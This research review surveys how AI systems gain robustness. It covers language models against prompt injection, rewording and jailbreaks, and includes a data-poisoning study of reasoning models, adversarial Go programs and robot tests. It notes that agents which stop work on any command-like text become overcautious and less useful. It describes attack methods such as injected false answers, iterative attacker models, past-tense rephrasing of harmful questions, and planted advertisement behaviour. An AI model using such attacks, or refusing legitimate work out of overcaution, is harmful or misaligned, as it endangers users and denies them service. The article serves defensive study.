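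GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the training. The models ran at roughly high reasoning effort, which may itself affect robustness. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 its most robust model to prompt injection to date, but acknowledged that the attacker had trained less on images, long conversations and requests for prohibited content. If trained robustness extends mainly to attacks similar to those used in training, GPT-5.6 is most likely to be weaker in those areas.

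### More attacks or more varied attacks

Training on a larger number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, by training models on the attacks each had found. Against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 percent. PISmith also supplied more training examples, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

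The researchers then tested the trained models on a different benchmark with three attacks absent from training, and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack. The Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks failed on 47.5 percent of tasks, compared with 27.5 percent for the one trained the same way on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the worse result in three of four comparisons.

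Each test had 40 tasks, so one task is worth 2.5 points. The large gap is 19 failures against 11, but two of the other comparisons differ by one task, including the only one that favored PISmith. The experiment is good evidence that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee better protection, but weak evidence that RL-Hammer is the better source of attacks.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept rewording a few successful strategies. To check, they extracted the strategies from each collection of attacks and scored, from 0 to 1, how well these could account for attacks outside it. RL-Hammer's score against Qwen stayed near 0.2 as its collection grew, and PISmith's scores also stopped improving early. The researchers then built an attacker that earns an extra reward for successful attacks unlike those it has already found, and its score reached about 0.6. Models trained with the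 full method failed on at most 10 percent of tasks under attacks that adapted to them. That method also changed how the defending model learns, so more varied attacks may not account for the whole improvement.

Training on the two older collections substantially lowered success rates on tasks without any attack. The Qwen model's rate fell from 62 percent to between 49 and 61, depending on the attacks and the training method, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 40 percent to between 15 and 30. An agent can resist injections by stopping work whenever a document contains something like a command, but this makes it much less useful. The spam classifiers in the study by Howe and colleagues couldn't do this because they always had to choose a label.

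### Rewording

Most users who change a prompt have no hostile intent and are just rewording a request or mistyping a word. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared methods for training models to handle such changes, using four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others that posed different kinds of task. Each dataset had several templates, or alternative wordings of the task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer.

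The simplest effective method was to train on many templates but use only one in each batch. This raised the score with the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 on the smallest Llama model and from 0.31 to 0.45 on the smallest Qwen model. Putting every template for an example into the same batch worked less well. The researchers found that different templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of the model's weights in conflicting directions, so the updates partly canceled out.

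They also tested two methods that explicitly train for consistency. PPCL penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities when the wording changes. CoIN pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts that mean the same thing. Both improved the kind of consistency they trained for but didn't produce the more general skill, and neither reliably beat the simple method. PPCL made the two Llama models more consistent than any other method did on data like its training data, but this advantage disappeared on the unseen tasks. With CoIN, prompts with the same meaning had similar representations when followed by the correct answer, as in training, but much less similar ones when the model saw the prompt alone.

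The difference between a model's best and worst template was still 40 to 57 percent of its performance with every method. Greater size did not reliably close this gap. With ordinary single-template training, the larger Llama model was much less sensitive to wording than the smaller one, but the two Qwen models were about equally sensitive.

*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer method that trains on pairs of clean and noisy prompts. The method raised average accuracy on noisy prompts by 3.64 percent over CoIN. Since CoIN often does no better than training on varied templates, this gain doesn't show that the extra complexity is worthwhile. The training and test prompts also contained the same broad types of noise (changes to characters, words and sentences), so the result gives little evidence of how well the method handles unfamiliar noise.

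### Typing errors in requests for code

Much of the robustness to typing errors and rewording may come from ordinary fine-tuning. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested six code-writing models, two of which were the same model at different numerical precision. They compared the original models with copies fine-tuned on ordinary programming requests and copies fine-tuned on altered ones. Their main measure was relative degradation:

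relative degradation = (success on unaltered prompts − success on altered prompts) / success on unaltered prompts

Success is the share of problems for which the model's program passes all the tests. Averaged over the models, relative degradation was 78.2 percent before fine-tuning, 12.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2 percent after fine-tuning on altered requests. About 93 percent of the total improvement was therefore incidental, since it came from fine-tuning without altered requests.

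Ordinary fine-tuning raised average success from 26.1 to 30.9 percent on unaltered prompts and from 6.2 to 26.3 percent on altered ones, so better programming alone doesn't explain the improvement on altered prompts. The original models had learned mainly to continue code. One likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught them to treat the description in the prompt as a request, which made its exact wording matter less.

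The extra gain from altered training data is smaller than relative degradation suggests. The altered data raised average success on altered prompts by only half a percentage point, from 26.3 to 26.8 percent, while success on unaltered prompts fell by one point. The table shows the same problem for StarCoderBase-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, with success rates in percent for each type of change.

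| Fine-tuning data | Unaltered prompts | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary requests | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on word changes barely improved success on prompts with typing errors, which rose from 14.3 to 14.5 percent. Relative degradation under typing errors fell from 33 to 15 percent, but mainly because the model had become worse on unaltered prompts. On prompts with word changes, the model trained on ordinary requests did better than the one trained on word changes, at 18.4 percent compared with 16.5.

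The copy trained on all three kinds of change scored 0.1 to 2.3 points higher than the ordinary fine-tuned copy on each kind, but lost about 1 point on unaltered prompts. A developer whose users make many typing errors might accept that trade-off. Training this model on only one kind of change usually left it worse at handling the other kinds than ordinary fine-tuning did.

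## Does longer reasoning make a language model robust without targeted training?

Developers who train a language model against attacks have to choose the attacks in advance, and the protection often weakens when the attack changes. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and a developer can let them write more steps without knowing anything about the attack. If longer reasoning also made attacks fail, robustness would come from a general ability to work through problems.

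### More reasoning against a fixed attack

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, more robust to attacks. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks they studied. They changed only how much computation the models spent on reasoning, and measured how often attacks of different strengths succeeded.

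Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial, so that it was clear what the model should do and whether an attack had worked. A prompt contained a math problem and a marked passage, with an instruction to ignore the passage. The attacker could write anything in the passage to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with solved examples that all gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. In another, a second language model proposed an attack, received feedback on how it had failed, and tried again, up to 25 times.

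For an attack of fixed strength, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned longer. Sometimes it rose at first, probably because doing what the attack asked, multiplying an answer by seven, also takes some computation. The pattern was similar when the researchers hid instructions in a web page the model needed to answer a question. More reasoning cut the success rate to zero in most settings.

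Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview violate its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, and the researchers tested each level's prompts on the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
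| Success of prompts from other levels (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

An attempt's chance of success fell from about 9 percent at the lowest level to about 4 percent at the highest. That is a useful gain, but 4 percent is not close to zero. With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle three levels mean little.

### Ambiguous rules and other exceptions

More reasoning did not reliably help when the rule was unclear. In one test, the attacking model received a harmful question and could rephrase it freely. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing signs of bad intent. In a related test, the researchers put harmful questions into the past tense. When one question asked how people had plagiarized academic work in previous years, the model described copying without attribution in general terms. The automated grader counted this as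 a violation, although the answer contained nothing illegal.

Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies, rather than a lack of robustness. That is plausible for the plagiarism question, but real content policies have many unclear cases that an attacker can look for. Reasoning can't settle what a vague rule requires, although it can help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar input.

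An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, at every reasoning level except the lowest. The extra reasoning may not have caused these failures, since a confusing input could lead to both longer reasoning and a successful attack.

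Images were another exception. On 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool vision models, the attack success rate against a version of o1 fell only from 46 to 39 percent.

### Is the gain incidental?

The tests with harmful requests relied on policies that the o1 models had already learned in safety training, so the models' resistance to those requests is at least partly trained. The math tasks are a better test of incidental robustness, because probably no one trained o1 to resist claims that every answer is 42.

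Even there, earlier training may have helped. In one published chain of thought, o1 is given a multiplication problem and a passage full of false answers. It first writes that its reply should comply with OpenAI's policies, and then that it should ignore the passage. OpenAI had also trained an earlier model to rank instructions by their source. If o1 had similar training, its ability to ignore the passage came partly from that training.

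The researchers changed only the amount of reasoning, so the resulting gain in robustness is incidental with respect to these attacks. It may still depend on earlier training. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the experiment on a copy of o1 without safety training.

### Open models and visible reasoning

The benefit extends beyond OpenAI's models. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 percent. The prompts told the models not to follow such instructions, so the extra reasoning probably helped them apply a stated rule. Robustness to harmful requests barely changed.

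The effect reversed when the researchers assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning and counted harmful or secret text there as a failure. Longer reasoning gives such text more chances to appear. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the probability of at least one failure in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each reasoning token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. This added risk from longer reasoning matters most when the prompt contains a secret, because a password in visible reasoning has already leaked. It matters less for injected instructions, where the attacker usually needs to change the model's final output. Hiding the reasoning does not remove the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons, since it may take an unsafe action before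 giving its final answer.

### The RICH hypothesis

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why reasoning helped so much against text attacks and so little against altered images. Under its Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), extra computation helps more when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model has to interpret an input before it can apply a rule to it, and adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar. Models that are already robust should therefore gain most from reasoning.

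One of their examples is an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, a vision-language model without adversarial training, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the researchers gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for a category, it chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Delta2-LLaVA, a related model with extensive adversarial training, described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird when it reasoned a little and the right one when it reasoned more.

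To test the hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues compared these two models with FARE-LLaVA, whose image encoder had received light adversarial training. An attacker with full access to each model altered a photograph to make the model misname an object's shape, color or texture, for example by calling a ball a cube. The researchers then added an instruction to trust the text over the image, along with up to five copies of a correct description. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed without this text and with five copies. An attack counted as a failure if it did not succeed within 100 steps.

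| Model | Limit in adversarial training | Steps at attack limit 8/255 | Steps at 16/255 | Steps at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | No such training | 6.0 → 10.0 | 5.7 → 8.8 | 5.2 → 8.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 2/255 | 63.0 → 86.3 | 17.8 → 31.3 | 8.3 → 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 8/255 | All attacks failed | 98.6 → all failed | 13.8 → 61.1 |

The text helped FARE-LLaVA less as the attack grew, as the hypothesis predicts, but it helped Delta2-LLaVA a great deal against the largest attack. Prior robustness alone does not explain this pattern. FARE-LLaVA at 16/255 and Delta2-LLaVA at 64/255 both faced attacks eight times larger than those in their training, and they started from similar numbers of steps, 17.8 and 13.8. The text then added about 14 steps for FARE-LLaVA and 47 for Delta2-LLaVA. This is probably because Delta2-LLaVA was also trained to follow instructions about attacked images,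 whereas in FARE-LLaVA only the image encoder was trained on attacked images.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of reasoning. First, the models did no extended reasoning. Their extra computation consisted of reading repeated text that revealed the answer, and random text of the same length helped less, so the content mattered. Second, successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA at the largest limit made the ball look like a cube, so answering "cube" is not clearly a failure of robustness.

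### Multiplying the two kinds of robustness

A second experiment comes closer to ordinary reasoning. McDonald and colleagues asked five models to classify the same 200 altered photographs that had fooled o1, either directly or after describing the image in a chain of thought. The last column shows accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. Each cell lists the result without the chain of thought first, then the result with it.

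| Model | Adversarial training | Originals (%) | Altered (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 55 → 54 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 91 → 92 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 100 → 101 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 | 43 → 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 | 23 → 27 |

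The chain of thought raised accuracy on altered photographs by 6.5 points for LLaVA-v1.5 and 11 for Delta2-LLaVA. If the benefits of reasoning and adversarial training simply added up, these gains would be equal. A product fits better:

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × share of accuracy kept

Reasoning made the LLaVA models more accurate but barely changed the share of that accuracy they kept under attack, whereas adversarial training raised that share. This would explain why the most robust model gained most from reasoning, but it also makes the gain weaker evidence that reasoning improves robustness. If an attack brings the share close to zero, more reasoning of this kind will hardly help.

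The product is only a rough description of a small experiment. McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models benefited significantly on altered photographs, but LLaVA-v1.5, which was not adversarially trained, missed their strict threshold with a p-value of 0.04. Its gain was only 3 points, or six photographs, smaller than FARE-LLaVA's. A factorial test would compare the gains directly, but it would need many more images.

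The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, and averaged 30 runs to reduce noise. Thousands of tokens of reasoning produced significant gains on the altered photographs only after they had adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. In one case, the fine-tuned model mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it 4 times, concluded that the snout was absent and answered incorrectly.

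However, models that started out more robust did not always gain more from longer reasoning. Versions of InternVL fine-tuned against smaller attacks started with higher accuracy on altered photographs but improved less with more reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain. These versions were also less accurate on the original photographs, so a developer would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of needing less reasoning.

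### Reasoning models in 2026

The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate in newer models because their developers also train them against attacks. Willison (2026), in *26th June 2026*, credits this training with making prompt injection much harder. The most useful comparisons test the same model with extended reasoning on and off. Two summaries of Anthropic's tests, *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, give the following attack success rates.

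| Model | Test | Standard mode (%) | Extended reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding, 200 attempts | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Reasoning cut the success rate by at most 43 percent, while the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed about thirtyfold. It is hard to test here whether robust models gain most from reasoning, because the two most robust models almost never failed without it. Reasoning may also sometimes reduce robustness. The article *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic found the model more susceptible to certain attacks with extended reasoning.

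Reasoning alone does not make a language model robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which every model used extended reasoning. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 percent of cases and against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.2 percent. For most other companies' models, the figure was between 24 and 53 percent. The comparison is not entirely even, because the Claude models ran with general safety classifiers that sometimes passed a request to an older model. But Fable 5.1 was about equally robust when it answered requests itself, so the classifiers probably explain little of the gap.

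Reasoning models can also fail under pressure over a long conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that most of nine reasoning models withstood such pressure significantly better than models without extended reasoning, but misleading suggestions succeeded against all nine. Half the failures came from models doubting a previous answer or giving in to social pressure. Long chains of thought also made the models overconfident, so a defense based on their stated confidence failed.

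Longer reasoning is even less dependable when the flaw is in the model's training. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) planted harmful patterns in the training data of reasoning models. A pattern that made the model insert advertisements succeeded about 80 percent of the time, however much the model reasoned. For a planted conceptual error, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the attack's success by 12 percent, as the model began to correct itself. With 4,096 tokens or more, the model reintroduced the error.

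## Control: game players and robots

A network that plays a game or controls a robot acts many times in a row, and each action affects the situation it faces next. One error can lead to situations that never occurred in training, and an opponent can cause such errors on purpose.

Go is perhaps the most favorable test for the view that robustness comes with skill, because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs learn by playing an opponent of their own strength. Robustness here means continuing to play well in the positions an unusual opponent creates.

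### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and how likely KataGo is to win. KataGo uses these estimates to search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. It learned by self-play, or training on games against itself.

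In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, to defeat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
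3. It begins against an early, weak version of KataGo. When it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary, trained with 0.13 percent of the compute used for KataGo, won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack.

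The researchers then repeated the training against the corrected program and obtained a different adversary, using about 14 percent as much compute as was used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the uncorrected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. But the adversary lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo easily beats, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

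The weakness involves groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. People can learn to see the threat and avoid it easily. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups.

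More search helped KataGo, much as longer reasoning helped language models, but did not remove the weakness. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attack required more than 2,200 days of computation on one graphics processor, but once the weakness is known, others can exploit it without repeating that computation. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

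### Three defenses in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. They evaluated each defended program against earlier attacks, then trained new adversaries against it. The table gives the adversaries' win rates and, where the paper states it with the result, the size of KataGo's search in visits.

| Defense | Earlier attacks (%) | New adversaries (%) |
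|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 0 | 92; 56 against a later version at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Low single digits | 90; 42 at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 2.5 at 512 visits | 78 at 65,536 visits |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The training stopped the original adversary completely, but Tseng and colleagues restored its win rate to 92 percent by fine-tuning it with 8 percent of the compute used for the defense. Its new strategy differed only slightly from the old one. After the developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, another ring attack beat the May version more often than not, even at 65,536 visits.

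The researchers also found an unrelated weakness by starting training from an earlier, less specialized adversary. The resulting adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops it from recapturing. The adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

*Repeated adversarial training.* In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 90 percent of its games against the last one, which was trained with 26 percent as much compute. All the adversaries attacked rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations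 subtle and about equally hard to defend against.

This defense gave some protection. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 percent of the defended program's compute, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97 percent against an undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Further rounds might help more, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

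*A new architecture.* If convolutional networks judge groups too locally, a vision transformer might avoid the problem, since attention connects distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play to about the level of top human players. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution is evidently not the only cause, though a larger transformer might be more robust, since this one was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search.

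Self-play is a more likely cause. A program that trains only against itself rarely encounters strategies it would not choose, so it may never learn to exploit or defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using algorithms designed to find an unexploitable strategy, but did not test either.

The results in Go are strong evidence against the idea that skill alone makes a program robust to attack. They are also consistent with the view that trained robustness extends little beyond the attacks used in training, since protection against one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to another. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

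### Randomizing the simulator

Most robots face no opponent. Their usual difficulty is that developers train them in a simulator, where friction, weights and delays differ from those in the real world. Domain randomization is deliberate training for robustness to this difference.

1. The developer lists properties of the simulator that may be wrong, such as friction, object size, motor strength and lighting.
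2. The developer chooses a range for each property.
3. Each training episode uses values drawn at random from these ranges.
4. The network learns to perform well on average across the episodes, without direct access to the values.
5. The developer then runs the network on the real robot, in the hope that the real world resembles one of the simulated ones.

The best-known example is the robot hand with which OpenAI solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, and a neural network trained entirely in simulation controlled the fingers. Training began in a single simulated world. Whenever the network did well enough at the edge of a range of simulated conditions, the training algorithm automatically widened that range, so the difficulty grew with the network's skill. The hand solved the cube in about 60 percent of attempts with easier scrambles and 20 percent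 with the hardest.

The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to an unfamiliar world by observing the effects of its actions. When the researchers erased this memory during a run, the hand slowed for a while and then recovered. This ability to adjust helps explain why a single network could cope with so many simulated worlds, since it did not need one way of moving that suited them all.

OpenAI also tried changes that were not in training, such as putting a rubber glove on the hand, tying fingers together and pushing the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still perform most of the movements, though less well. This suggests that the training carried over to unfamiliar disturbances, but the evidence is mostly from demonstrations. The glove was also not entirely new, because it changes friction, which the simulator had varied.

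Randomization prepares a network for average conditions within the chosen ranges. To prepare it for worse ones, Pinto and colleagues trained a second network in 2017 to push the simulated robot in the most damaging way. If π is the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and ν is the adversary's, the objective is

max over π of min over ν of E[ total reward ]

The two networks take turns training, as in the rounds of attack and defense in Go. The resulting robots also coped better with changes in their mass or the friction of the ground, although the adversary had only applied forces. Pinto and colleagues had expected this because an error in the simulator's physics has much the same effect as an extra force.

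### A proof that exploration can bring robustness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can produce a similar effect without any disturbances in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible. The maximum-entropy version also rewards it for choosing its actions unpredictably:

maximize over π: E[ Σ over t of ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here r is the reward for action a in state s. H is the entropy of the policy's choices, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The constant α sets how much entropy counts. Developers usually add this term to encourage exploration, so that the policy doesn't settle on the first method that works.

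In 2021 Eysenbach and Levine proved that policies trained this way are also robust to certain changes in the reward and in the way the world responds to actions. For a single decision with α = 1, the argument about rewards is short. Suppose an adversary may lower the reward for each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises it, provided that

log Σ over a of exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε

The adversary does the most damage by choosing Δ(a) = log π(a) + ε, which makes the actions that the policy favors relatively worse. The expected loss is then ε − H(π), so the worst-case reward is

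E[ r(a) ] + H(π) − ε

This is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant. A policy that maximizes reward plus entropy therefore also maximizes its reward against this adversary.

For example, suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each with a reward of 1, and ε is log 2 (about 0.69). If the robot always takes the left route, the adversary can cut its reward to almost 0.31. If it chooses each route half the time, its expected reward can't fall below 1, because the adversary can lower the reward on one route only by raising it at least as much on the other.

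The result for changed dynamics is weaker because it gives a lower bound on performance rather than an equality, and it requires a modified reward. It covers changes that do not make the ordinary outcomes of actions much rarer than they were in training. The adversary has a budget for the whole episode, so it can make small changes throughout or larger ones at a few steps.

Robustness from maximum-entropy training is incidental when the developer adds entropy only for exploration. A policy that has learned several ways to do a task has others to use when one becomes worse. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues used a maximum-entropy method to teach a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground, and the robot then managed slopes and steps without further training.

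But the guarantee is limited, because the developer does not choose the protected set directly and a real training run may not find the best policy. The proof also assumes that the policy observes the true state of the world, so the guarantee does not cover moved cameras or noisy images, which are among the main problems for robots that rely on vision.

### Seven changes to a robot's test

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models succeed more than 95 percent of the time.

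In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of these tests and evaluated ten models. They moved the external camera, changed the robot arm's starting pose, reworded instructions, changed the lighting or background textures, added noise or blur to the images, and added or moved objects. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only (%) | π0 (%) | π0-FAST (%) | UniVLA (%) |
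|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera view | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

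Success on the original tasks is a poor predictor of robustness here. Among the models in the table, π0-FAST had the lowest success rate on those tasks but the highest under new camera views. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT were within 2 points of each other on the original tasks but 55 points apart when the camera moved.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were large. The camera could move up to twice as far away, or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A person operating the robot through that camera would also need time to adjust. The drops in performance for new starting poses are harder to excuse, because the task and the view of the objects stay the same.

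Much of the difference in robustness to camera views came from the hardware. The standard OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and moving the external camera doesn't affect those. When the researchers blacked out the external camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, the success rate was close to zero.

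Several of the models also performed almost as well when the researchers added distracting objects to the scene, but failed much more often when the target was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorized where to reach.

### Robustness from ignoring the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. A model that never uses the instruction would be unaffected by rewording, so this apparently moderate robustness could come from models ignoring the instruction.

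To test this explanation, Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction with a blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed about the same on one group of LIBERO tasks and fell substantially only on the group with the longest tasks. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

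A robust model should change its behavior when, and only when, the correct action changes. OpenVLA-OFT's behavior stayed the same under irrelevant changes to its input largely because it also failed to respond to relevant ones. If a scene in training always comes with the same task, the image alone identifies the task, so training does little to teach the model to use the instruction.

When instructions were reworded, π0 lost 33 points and the older OpenVLA lost 50. A model that ignored instructions completely would have lost nothing, so Fei and colleagues overstate their finding when they say that models tend to ignore instructions completely. Their evidence is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT.

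Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, found a similar problem in short movements. They trained a model on instructions such as moving up or down, each paired with an image from the same demonstration. The model moved in the right direction 98 percent of the time. But when they swapped only the image for one from the opposite movement, it moved in the instructed direction 35 percent of the time, less often than chance, so the image had more influence than the instruction.

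### Training on the changes, or on more robots

Fei and colleagues next generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with changes like those in the benchmark and used them to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT. This is deliberate robustness training, similar to domain randomization.

Broad pretraining is an alternative that doesn't target these changes. In *TBD-VLA*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 160,000 demonstrations from several types of robot, then fine-tuned it on the original LIBERO tasks. They compared it with the same model without the robot pretraining. Neither version had trained on the altered LIBERO scenes. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Plus before and after each kind of training.

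| Change | Training on altered scenes (%) | Broad robot pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 55.6 → 92.8 | 29.4 → 87.8 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 → 30.3 | 62.9 → 60.4 |
| Instruction wording | 81.0 → 85.8 | 52.1 → 77.4 |
| Lighting | 92.7 → 94.9 | 89.4 → 95.8 |
| Background | 91.0 → 93.9 | 88.8 → 88.8 |
| Image noise | 78.6 → 89.3 | 61.7 → 89.9 |
| Object layout | 68.7 → 77.6 | 79.0 → 84.4 |
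| Average of the seven | 69.9 → 80.7 | 66.2 → 83.5 |

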